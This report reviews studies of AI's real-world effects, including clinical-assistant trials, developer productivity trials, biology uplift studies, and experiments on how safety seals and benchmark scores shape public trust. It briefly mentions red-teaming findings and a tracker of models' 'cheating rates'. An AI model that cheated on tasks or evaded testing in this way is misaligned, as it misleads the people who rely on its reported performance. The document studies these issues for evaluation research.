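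The study shows that AI can diagnose written cases very well, but it can't show that anyone would be healthier, because no patient's treatment depended on the answers. Microsoft plans a hospital study in which consenting patients will use the system alongside their normal treatment, and researchers will compare its recommendations with doctors' decisions. That study will show whether patients recover better with the system only if the researchers also compare these patients' health with that of patients who don't use it.

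Google has already taken a similar step with AMIE, a chatbot that interviews patients before an appointment. Libnanews' *AMIE* (2026) describes a study in Boston in which 98 patients completed both the conversation and the appointment. A doctor watched every conversation and never had to stop one for safety reasons. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the rate of such stops is about 3% for similar patients with a doctor watching. Clinicians gave 44 responses about appointments where they had read AMIE's report, and in 33 of them they described the report as helpful for preparation. These results are encouraging, but the study tested whether the chatbot could work safely in a clinic and did not measure whether patients did better because of it.

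### Two studies in Kenyan clinics

Some of the best evidence of benefit comes from Penda Health, which runs primary-care clinics in Nairobi. As its clinicians type notes during a visit, a tool called AI Consult, which uses GPT-4o, checks the notes in the background. It shows a green light if it finds no problem, yellow if it has advice, and red if it finds something critical, but the clinician makes every decision.

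OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) reports on 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Clinicians with the AI tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. OpenAI supplied the model and helped run the study, but independent physicians judged the errors.

Clinicians at first ignored more than 35% of critical warnings, according to Sofi's *Kenya Study Shows AI Cut Medical Errors but Exposes Deeper Implementation Challenges*, and Penda's managers had to track the ignored alerts and coach clinicians to use the advice. Visits with the tool also took longer, a median of 16.43 minutes compared with 13.01. A clinic that can't hire more staff would therefore see fewer people, and patients who never get an appointment aren't counted in an error rate. Patients' reports of how they fared did not differ significantly between the groups.

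A later randomised trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, addressed patients' health more directly. It tested a newer version, AI Consult 2.0, with more than 9,600 patients in 16 clinics. According to WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), six Kenyan family doctors judged diagnoses and treatment plans better when clinicians had the tool, which cost only 4 cents per patient. Clinicians with the tool also prescribed antibiotics about as often but spent less on them.

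This is a clear benefit in the quality of care, though some of the improvement may be in record-keeping, because the doctors graded written notes and the tool prompts clinicians to fill gaps in their notes.

ICT&health and WEMU both report that the trial found no significant effect on treatment failures, such as deaths or symptoms that didn't go away. ICT&health's *Generatieve AI verbetert besluitvorming in huisartsenzorg* ("Generative AI improves decision-making in primary care") gives failure rates within 14 days of 2.2% with the tool and 2.0% without it, while WEMU describes a 23% decrease. A statistical adjustment for differences between the groups might explain the discrepancy.

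The trial was too small to settle the question. With 4,800 patients per group and a normal failure rate of 2.0%, it would have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement only if the tool cut the rate by more than a third, to about 1.3%. Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the trial, told WEMU that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. By the same calculation, a trial that large could detect a fall from 2.0% to 1.8%.

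A tool could therefore help some patients a great deal without measurably changing the average outcome. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, saw a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert prompted her to check his heart, and she heard a sound that led to a diagnosis of a congenital heart defect. She says she would otherwise have sent him home. A trial of ordinary visits might miss a benefit like this, though one case can't establish how often the tool helps.

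### Programmers who thought they were faster

Software is a harder test of the idea that capable models help people, because models do exceptionally well on coding benchmarks. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

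The programmers took an average of 19% longer per task with AI than without it (95% confidence interval, 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a 39% reduction, and machine learning experts 38%.

Earlier experiments had found large gains, but they used different tasks or measures. In one, programmers built a very simple web server 56% faster with AI, a task that resembles many examples in a model's training data. Other studies counted lines of code or completed changes, and AI can increase both without helping programmers get more work done. Becker and colleagues avoided this problem with counting output by having programmers define each task before anyone knew whether they could use AI for it.

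The sixteen programmers were a small and unusual group, working on large projects they knew well, and Becker and colleagues warn against assuming that the slowdown would occur in other settings or with later models. The gap between the programmers' beliefs and their measured times is probably the more lasting finding. A company that surveyed them would have wrongly concluded that its product saved them time.

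METR, which ran the trial, began another in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers. METR (2026) reports that the ten who had also taken part in the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR believes the true savings were larger, because many programmers refused to join a study that would make them do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they had held back some tasks.

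Such choices can hide a large benefit. Suppose a programmer has nine tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours without AI and two hours with it. AI cuts her total time by 47%, from 38 hours to 20. If she keeps the tenth task out of the study because she dreads having to do it without AI, the study will show no saving. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that recent models speed programmers up materially, and that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much.

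Surveys are an imperfect substitute for trials. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent estimated that AI made them three times as fast. The median estimate for March 2025, when the first trial measured a slowdown, was that AI had already made respondents' work 1.3 times as valuable. The survey covered different people and value isn't the same as speed, so the results don't strictly conflict. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

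Faster programmers may also create work for others. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes data from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Individual output rose, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per change all grew several times faster. These data aren't from a randomised trial, so other changes at the companies may be partly responsible. Still, METR's trials measured only the time of the person doing the task, so they would have missed any extra time a colleague spent checking the work.

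### When benchmarks overstate danger

Benchmarks can also overstate what people will do with a model's help when the aim is harmful. Models do well on tests of biological knowledge, so companies and governments worry that the models could help beginners do dangerous laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in a real laboratory, one group could use the internet and the other could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

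Hong and colleagues found that 5.2% of people with AI and 6.6% of those without it completed a core set of tasks, which was not a significant difference. So few people finished that the trial can't rule out a considerable effect in either direction. They conclude that the models did not substantially increase completion but were associated with a modest benefit overall.

Beginners gained much more on computer-based biology tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Even a study with human participants can therefore mislead if it leaves out the practical work. A company that relied on the benchmarks or the computer tasks would probably have overestimated how much its model helped people in the laboratory.

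Overestimating a danger usually does less harm than underestimating it, though it can lead a company to withhold help from legitimate researchers. The laboratory trial also found little effect with models from mid-2025, but much stronger ones have since replaced them, so the result doesn't show that the effect is still small.

### What trials leave out

Companies release models faster than researchers can recruit patients, follow them and publish the results, and this affects every trial described here. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024 and published in February 2026. The second Kenyan trial tested a tool that used GPT-4o, but its results appeared only a few months before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Some findings, such as people's tendency to leave out symptoms, will outlast the models, but the exact size of a benefit or harm probably won't.

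Short trials also miss slow effects. Emotional dependence on a chatbot can take months to develop, and a clinician who relies on alerts for years may become worse at noticing problems without them. Researchers could follow people for longer, but the models they tested would be even older by the time the results came out.

Effects on a whole society are even harder to measure. Suppose half of a town's residents use a pharmacy chain's chatbot, and the chain responds by dismissing its pharmacists. Now nobody in the town can ask a pharmacist for advice, including the residents who don't use the chatbot. A trial that compares the two halves will still find that the chatbot helps, because it measures only the difference between them, and losing the pharmacists hurts both.

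In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) call a system's immediate outputs first-order effects, the longer-term results of its use second-order effects, and broader changes in society third-order effects. Benchmarks can measure how often a system answers accurately, but not whether an AI assistant improves the quality of people's work or how it will change their jobs. Schwartz and colleagues argue that nobody has built the institutions needed to study those questions properly.

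Under one proposal, evaluators and the people with a stake in a system would first agree on which problem to address and what improvement they want. Red teamers would then look for ways the system fails, and field tests would measure how often those failures occur in regular use. Hundreds or thousands of people would use the system over days or weeks, with random assignment where possible, and report what they did afterwards. NIST's pilot included a small version of such a test. Universities, companies and civil society groups would come together in shared testing hubs, where an organisation could ask independent testers to study its own question.

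A red teamer might discover that the pharmacy's chatbot fails on shop-brand names, and a field test would show how many customers use such names and what they do with the answer. That would be a large improvement on 500 fixed questions. But Schwartz and colleagues want to run field tests in a protected environment, where participants would not actually take the extra tablets, so some uncertainty about real behaviour would remain. Their paper is also a proposal and has no results from a working hub.

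Schwartz and colleagues accept that this work is slower and more expensive than benchmarking, and that even feedback from thousands of people doesn't automatically reveal effects on democracy, employment or education. Researchers can measure some of these effects by randomising whole towns instead of individual customers. The loss of pharmacists would then show up as a harm of the chatbot, because towns without the chatbot would keep their pharmacists. But such a trial would need many towns and the cooperation of the companies that serve them, and there may be no unaffected group to compare with when the effect is on national politics.

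## How the public responds to safety testing

A test result can affect public confidence only if people hear about it. Pollsters have often asked Americans what safety testing they want, but far fewer researchers have measured how a seal, a score or a warning changes people's trust. Only experiments that measure this can show whether testing reassures people, and whether it reassures them about the right systems.

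### What people ask for

A large majority of Americans want AI companies to test their models and publish the results. The polling company Verasight surveyed 1,690 US adults on 18 and 19 June, at its own expense, for *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026). It found that 89% supported making companies "publicly disclose the results of safety testing for their most powerful AI systems". The same share supported independent review before release, and 80% wanted the federal government to have the power to block a risky system.

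US adults also prefer outside testers to the companies themselves. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, describes a 2025 Gallup survey run with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American competitiveness in technology. In the survey, 72% of US adults wanted independent experts to run safety tests before a release, 48% wanted the government to, and 37% wanted each company to. People could evidently choose more than one tester, since the figures total more than 100%.

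In March and April 2025, RAND asked 2,000 US adults how important it is for a responsible body to monitor and oversee AI systems that rival or exceed human abilities. On a ten-point scale, 78% chose 6 or more and 48% chose 10 (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, 2026).

Polls by advocacy groups show similar results but should be read with more caution, because the group chooses the questions. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, polled 1,007 likely voters for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). They preferred required safety reviews to voluntary ones by 65% to 22%. Support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across the eight ways the group asked about it. On a related question, 57% would ban a local data centre if the alternative was one with no AI-specific rules, compared with 38% if the alternative had safeguards. A majority clearly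 favours oversight, but its size depends a good deal on the wording.

Verasight's 89% is also partly due to the answer options, because people could choose only between two degrees of support and two of opposition. The same survey also asked whether people trusted the government or Anthropic more to determine whether a model was safe, and there they could decline to give an opinion. On that question, 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation, 30% chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic. The 89% therefore probably includes many people who had never thought about safety tests before they read the question.

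### Wanting tests and trusting the results

The polls found support for testing but didn't measure whether people who wanted tests went on to trust the systems that passed them. This support is therefore not evidence that testing creates confidence. A customer may want the pharmacy to publish its chatbot's test results because she doesn't trust the chatbot, and she may trust it even less after reading that 6 of the 500 answers were harmful.

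Distrust seems to explain part of the demand for testing. In the 2025 Gallup survey, 30% of people who wanted to keep safety rules even at the cost of slower development trusted AI at least somewhat, compared with 56% of those who wanted the fastest possible development. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, found a similar pattern in a nationally representative US survey from 2023. People who trusted AI companies more were less inclined to support slowing or banning advanced AI, while people who trusted the government more were more inclined to. Bullock and colleagues asked about restrictions, not tests, and a correlation can't show which attitude came first. But if distrust of companies makes people want restrictions, it could easily make them want tests too.

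Trust in both companies and government is low. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) gives the share of US adults with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and in US companies to develop and use it responsibly. The second survey took place in February 2026:

| Little or no confidence | Government, 2024 | Government, 2026 | Companies, 2024 | Companies, 2026 |
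|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 62% | 67% | 59% | 59% |
| Republicans | 70% | 61% | 60% | 53% |
| Democrats | 54% | 74% | 59% | 65% |

The overall figure for companies stayed the same only because the two parties moved in opposite directions. Between the surveys, a Republican president replaced a Democratic one. A change in safety testing is unlikely to have reassured one party while alarming the other, so politics probably explains much of the shift.

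Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier. Among adults under 30, the share fell from 30% to 20%. Trust fell even though the share of Americans who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI had risen from 64% to 70% in two years. However, the trust question covers every business that uses AI, and people may have been thinking about their jobs, since nearly eight in ten expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the US.

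These trends don't show that testing fails to reassure people either, since trust might have fallen further without it. To isolate the effect, researchers have to show test results, or a proxy for them, to some people and not to others.

### What a seal does to trust

Most of the experiments use certification seals, probably because a seal takes seconds to understand. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, surveyed 302 Swiss adults who matched the population in age and gender. Each participant picked one high-stakes use of AI, such as medical diagnosis, and one low-stakes use, such as recommending music, and rated from 0 to 100 how much they would trust the AI in each. They then read about the Digital Trust Label, a real Swiss seal, were told that both systems had earned it, and rated the systems again.

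Average trust rose from 49.4 to 58.5 for the high-stakes systems and from 66.7 to 73.3 for the low-stakes ones. Willingness to use the systems also rose. These effects are small to medium by the usual conventions, between about a quarter and a half of a standard deviation.

The study's design probably exaggerates the seal's effects. All participants answered the same questions before and after an explanation of the seal, so they could guess what the researchers expected. No comparison group rated the systems twice without a seal.

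The seal raised trust in a medical AI even though its 35 criteria do not cover how often a diagnosis is correct. They cover security, data protection, the reliability of the service and fair treatment of users. Some of the 12 people whom Scharowski and colleagues interviewed noticed that accuracy was missing and worried that a seal without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust". In the survey, 55.3% agreed that the seal addressed their concerns about AI, but 81.1% would rather use an AI system that had it.

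de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, used a stronger design, in which chance decided who saw a seal. In their first experiment, 128 people imagined applying for a job at a company that screened applicants with an invented AI system called MyJob. On seven-point scales, people who saw a seal rated the system's competence 0.95 points higher than those who did not, and their intention to use it 1.10 points higher.

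A second experiment, with 232 people, compared two kinds of seal with no seal. A plain seal raised competence ratings by 2.06 points. A seal that also listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI raised them by 2.63 points, although the list gave no further evidence that MyJob met the requirements.

The third experiment probably gives the best estimate of the effect's size, because its 846 participants came from a panel chosen to represent the UK population, whereas the first two experiments recruited mostly young people in Germany through social media and direct messages. In the third experiment, the more detailed seal raised ratings of competence by only about 0.8 points. The effect was about the same for high-stakes and low-stakes systems, which conflicts with the Swiss finding that seals matter more when the stakes are high.

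De Almeida and colleagues also found that a seal on one system can lower trust in another. Each participant in the third experiment rated two systems. People who saw a seal on one of them trusted the other less, and were less inclined to use it, than people who saw no seal on either.

Whether customers are wrong to trust a chatbot less because it has no safety seal depends on why it has none. Suppose 80 of 100 chatbots are sound and auditors give a seal only to sound ones. If 20 companies with sound chatbots apply, 60 of the 80 chatbots without a seal are sound, and a customer's confidence in them should fall only from 80% to 75%. If 70 such companies apply, only 10 of the remaining 30 are sound, and her confidence should fall to 33%. A customer who doesn't know how many companies applied can't tell how much less to trust a chatbot without a seal.

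People are less suspicious of an AI product without a trustworthiness seal when nobody points out that the seal is missing. In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) showed 100 people fictional smart fridges and voice assistants, some with a traffic-light seal for low, medium or high trustworthiness. Trust, intention to use and the price people would pay all rose with the level on the seal. Products without a seal got about the same ratings as those with the middle level. De Almeida and colleagues, by contrast, told participants outright that a system had not received a seal, which may explain why they rated it lower.

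If Pfeuffer's result holds in real markets, a company that expects the lowest level of a voluntary seal with several levels would do better not to apply, because customers would then treat its product as average. People in the disclosure experiments made a similar mistake when they were not suspicious enough of withheld information.

### Who stands behind the seal

In a preregistered online study, *In seal we trust?*, Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024) found that certification seals generally had no effect on trust in AI systems. Trust increased only when participants trusted the institution that issued the seal.

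Trust in the issuer may also explain why the other experiments found an effect. De Almeida and colleagues told participants that a specialised foundation had awarded the seal after a panel of experts checked the system against criteria from a European Commission expert group. The Swiss seal also came from a non-profit foundation and involved outside auditors. Both descriptions gave people good reasons to trust the issuer. However, researchers can't randomly assign people to trust an institution, and people who trust institutions may be easier to reassure.

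Kahdan, Stead and Salge (2024), in *How to Certify AI*, ran two conjoint experiments to test which features of a certificate matter most. In such experiments, people judge options that differ in several features at once, so researchers can work out how much each feature contributes. The certifying organisation mattered most to the 203 German participants. The criteria and frequency of certification had a moderate effect, and self-certification by a company had hardly any. For high-risk uses, participants found a certificate for the AI application itself more convincing than one for the company's development process or management.

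The last two findings matter for system cards because companies write the cards and run many of the tests themselves. The comparison is indirect, since a card isn't a certificate, but people who give a company no credit for certifying its own product may also give it little for testing its own model. The finding on high-risk uses suggests that tests of the released product would also impress them more than a description of the company's safety procedures would.

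It is hard to name a body whose safety seal most Americans would trust. Two-thirds of adults have little or no confidence in the federal government on AI, and judging by Pew's figures, a federal seal's reputation with each party would probably change with the president. When Sargent and colleagues asked whom people would trust most to manage and operate advanced AI, the most common answer was "none of the above". Among those who did choose an institution, more than half chose a multinational or public-private partnership. "Independent experts" do best in the polls, but an actual testing body may be less popular because it would have named staff, funders and critics.

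A seal that people doubt may be worse than no seal. *Why So Skeptical?* describes a 757-person online experiment on website seals. Scepticism about a seal made people more likely to suspect manipulation, mistrust the provider and feel unprotected.

An institution that issues safety seals can have a good reputation even if its tests are weak. If people respond mainly to the name on the seal, a weak test from a respected institution could reassure them as much as a strong one.

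### Whether confidence follows quality

The AI systems in the experiments by Scharowski, de Almeida and Pfeuffer did not exist, so nobody could trust them too much or too little. Pfeuffer deliberately left out real quality to study perception alone. These experiments can show that seals change confidence, but not that they make it better calibrated.

To test calibration, meaning whether people trust better systems more, researchers need systems that differ in quality. A pharmacy, for example, could give some customers a sound chatbot and others a faulty one, show a safety-testing seal to half of each group, and measure how much they rely on the answers. If the seal raises reliance on both chatbots equally, it has increased confidence without improving calibration.

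In a real market, the effect on calibration also depends on which systems get the seal. Suppose the seal raises trust in a system by 9 points out of 100, about the effect the Swiss survey found for high-stakes systems. If auditors give it to 90% of sound systems and 10% of faulty ones, the gap in trust between the two groups widens by 9 × (0.9 − 0.1), or 7.2 points. If they give it to 90% of sound systems and 80% of faulty ones, the gap widens by only 0.9 points, and average trust in the faulty systems rises by 7.2. An experiment that measured only the 9-point rise could not show whether the seal was useful or nearly useless for calibration.

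In a 2026 experiment, Wischnewski and colleagues had 644 people use an AI system to identify bacterial infestations, and varied both the system's reliability and whether it had a seal. *Certified But Imperfect*, a summary of the study by the consultancy OwnYourAI, gives the results. Before people used the system, their average trust was about 11% higher with a seal (3.53) than without one (3.19). People who saw the seal were also slightly less vigilant. After use, the system's reliability had the strongest influence on both trust and vigilance, and the seal no longer had a direct effect on either. An unreliable system disappointed people more if it had a seal, and this disappointment lowered their trust.

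People were able to correct a misleading first impression because the system made mistakes often enough for them to notice. They are much less likely to notice the rare harms that concern safety testers. If 0.1% of a chatbot's answers are harmful, about 95% of customers who ask it 50 questions will never get a harmful answer (0.999^50 ≈ 0.95), and some of the others won't recognise the one they get. A customer may therefore never learn enough about these harms to revise her first impression. Someone who reads a seal before a single important decision also has no chance to revise hers.

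The study also found a benefit that the trust ratings alone would not have shown. With the unreliable system, people followed correct advice more often if there was a seal. But a seal that made people accept all advice more readily would produce the same gain. Good reliance would also require them to reject wrong advice at least as often as they would without the seal.

### Showing people scores and faults

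*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment closest to publishing benchmark scores. The 330 participants each made 30 decisions, such as whether a hotel review was genuine or a skin lesion malignant. For each decision, they could answer alone or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems, and they earned 30 coins for every correct answer. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%.

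Some participants saw only the systems' names, while others also saw an accuracy score for each. Every good system had a high score, but so did a third of the bad ones, much as a model can do well on a benchmark and fail in use. Erlei and colleagues varied how many of the ten were bad, and this changed how much a high score was worth:

| Bad systems out of ten | Good systems among the high scorers | Chance that a high scorer is right | Gain from seeing scores, per ten decisions |
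|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 of 8 | 81% | 36.4 coins |
| 6 | 4 of 6 | 65% | 23.8 coins |
| 9 | 1 of 4 | 34% | 8.0 coins (not significant) |

In the first two pools, the scores led to roughly one more correct answer in every ten decisions. People used the scores to avoid bad systems, even though the scores were incomplete. But the scores did not significantly change how often people delegated.

People delegated about 60% of decisions when three systems were bad, 48% when six were, and 33% when nine were. They were right to delegate less as the number of bad systems rose, but the drop was too small. Based on earlier studies, Erlei and colleagues assumed that a typical participant would be right about 55% of the time alone. Such a person with access to the scores should have delegated every decision when three or six systems were bad, and none when nine were.

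Another 30 people faced the pool with nine bad systems and had full information, including the quality of each system's training data, so they could identify the good one with certainty. They still delegated only 57.7% of their decisions to it. Erlei and colleagues suggest that overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust of AI may explain this.

Benchmark scores may therefore help people choose between AI systems without helping them decide whether to use one at all, the decision that matters most for public confidence. The experiment was artificial in that the bad systems were right much less often than a coin toss, and participants learned after every decision whether they had been correct. People who use a real chatbot seldom get such clear feedback.

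In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, 418 UK adults rated 15 predictions by an AI system that looks for skin cancer in photographs. They could earn a bonus for estimating its performance accurately. Beforehand, four groups saw different examples of its predictions or none. A fifth group also received something like a published red-team finding. They were told that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the prediction a great deal, even though the skin lesion was the same.

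Only this warning reliably helped calibration, and only in people's ratings of individual predictions, not in the questionnaire about their trust in the system as a whole. Which 15 predictions people saw explained much more of the variation than anything they had read beforehand. Their calibration didn't improve as they went along, perhaps because nobody told them which predictions were correct.

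Specific warnings can also leave general trust unchanged when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. *Safety Nudges* (2026) tested a tool that alerts users to risks in a chatbot's answers as they read them. While they had the tool, people rated the answers as less often correct than before, but their overall trust in chatbots stayed about the same. The two ratings covered different periods, so the tool may not account for the whole change. Still, a poll only about trust in AI would not have shown that people had become more careful.

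People who do red teaming themselves may become warier of AI. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) reports interviews with people who had tried to make a language model produce stereotypes about their own group. Several had known of such risks only vaguely from the media and now took them seriously. One wanted schools to make red teaming compulsory so that children would not trust AI blindly. Interviews without a comparison group can't show how large or lasting the change was, or whether a better model would have left people less wary. But they do suggest that honest testing can reduce confidence, which is an improvement if confidence was too high.

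Studies of written reports have mostly involved professionals. *RiskRAG* (2025) compared the risk sections of existing model cards, the short documents that developers publish with their models, with fuller reports tied to particular uses. In studies of 181 AI developers, designers and media professionals, the fuller reports led to more cautious and deliberate choices between models. *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) tested a short, visual summary of an AI system's risks and benefits on readers who had to recommend or reject the system. The report's format had the largest effect on the quality of their work, and several readers, including compliance experts, found the card easy to use. This suggests that a 200-page system card could inform more people if it came with a good summary. Neither result shows that readers became more cautious about the riskier systems in particular. Testing that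 would require giving them reports on both safer and riskier systems.

No published experiment seems to have shown ordinary people a real system card, or a released model's benchmark scores or red-team findings, and then checked whether their confidence matched the model's quality. The seal experiments are only a partial substitute. They suggest that a short, favourable verdict from a trusted source somewhat raises confidence among people who haven't yet used a system, and that the same verdict from the company raises it less. But system cards, unlike seals, also report faults, so it isn't clear whether reading one would raise or lower the average person's trust.

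Researchers could test fairly cheaply whether publishing the results helps people calibrate their trust in a model. They could take the best and worst models in Gray Swan's tracker, remove the names, show each participant the cheating rate of one of them, and ask how much of a paid task the participant would hand over to that model. If both groups handed over the same amount, publishing the results would not have improved calibration.
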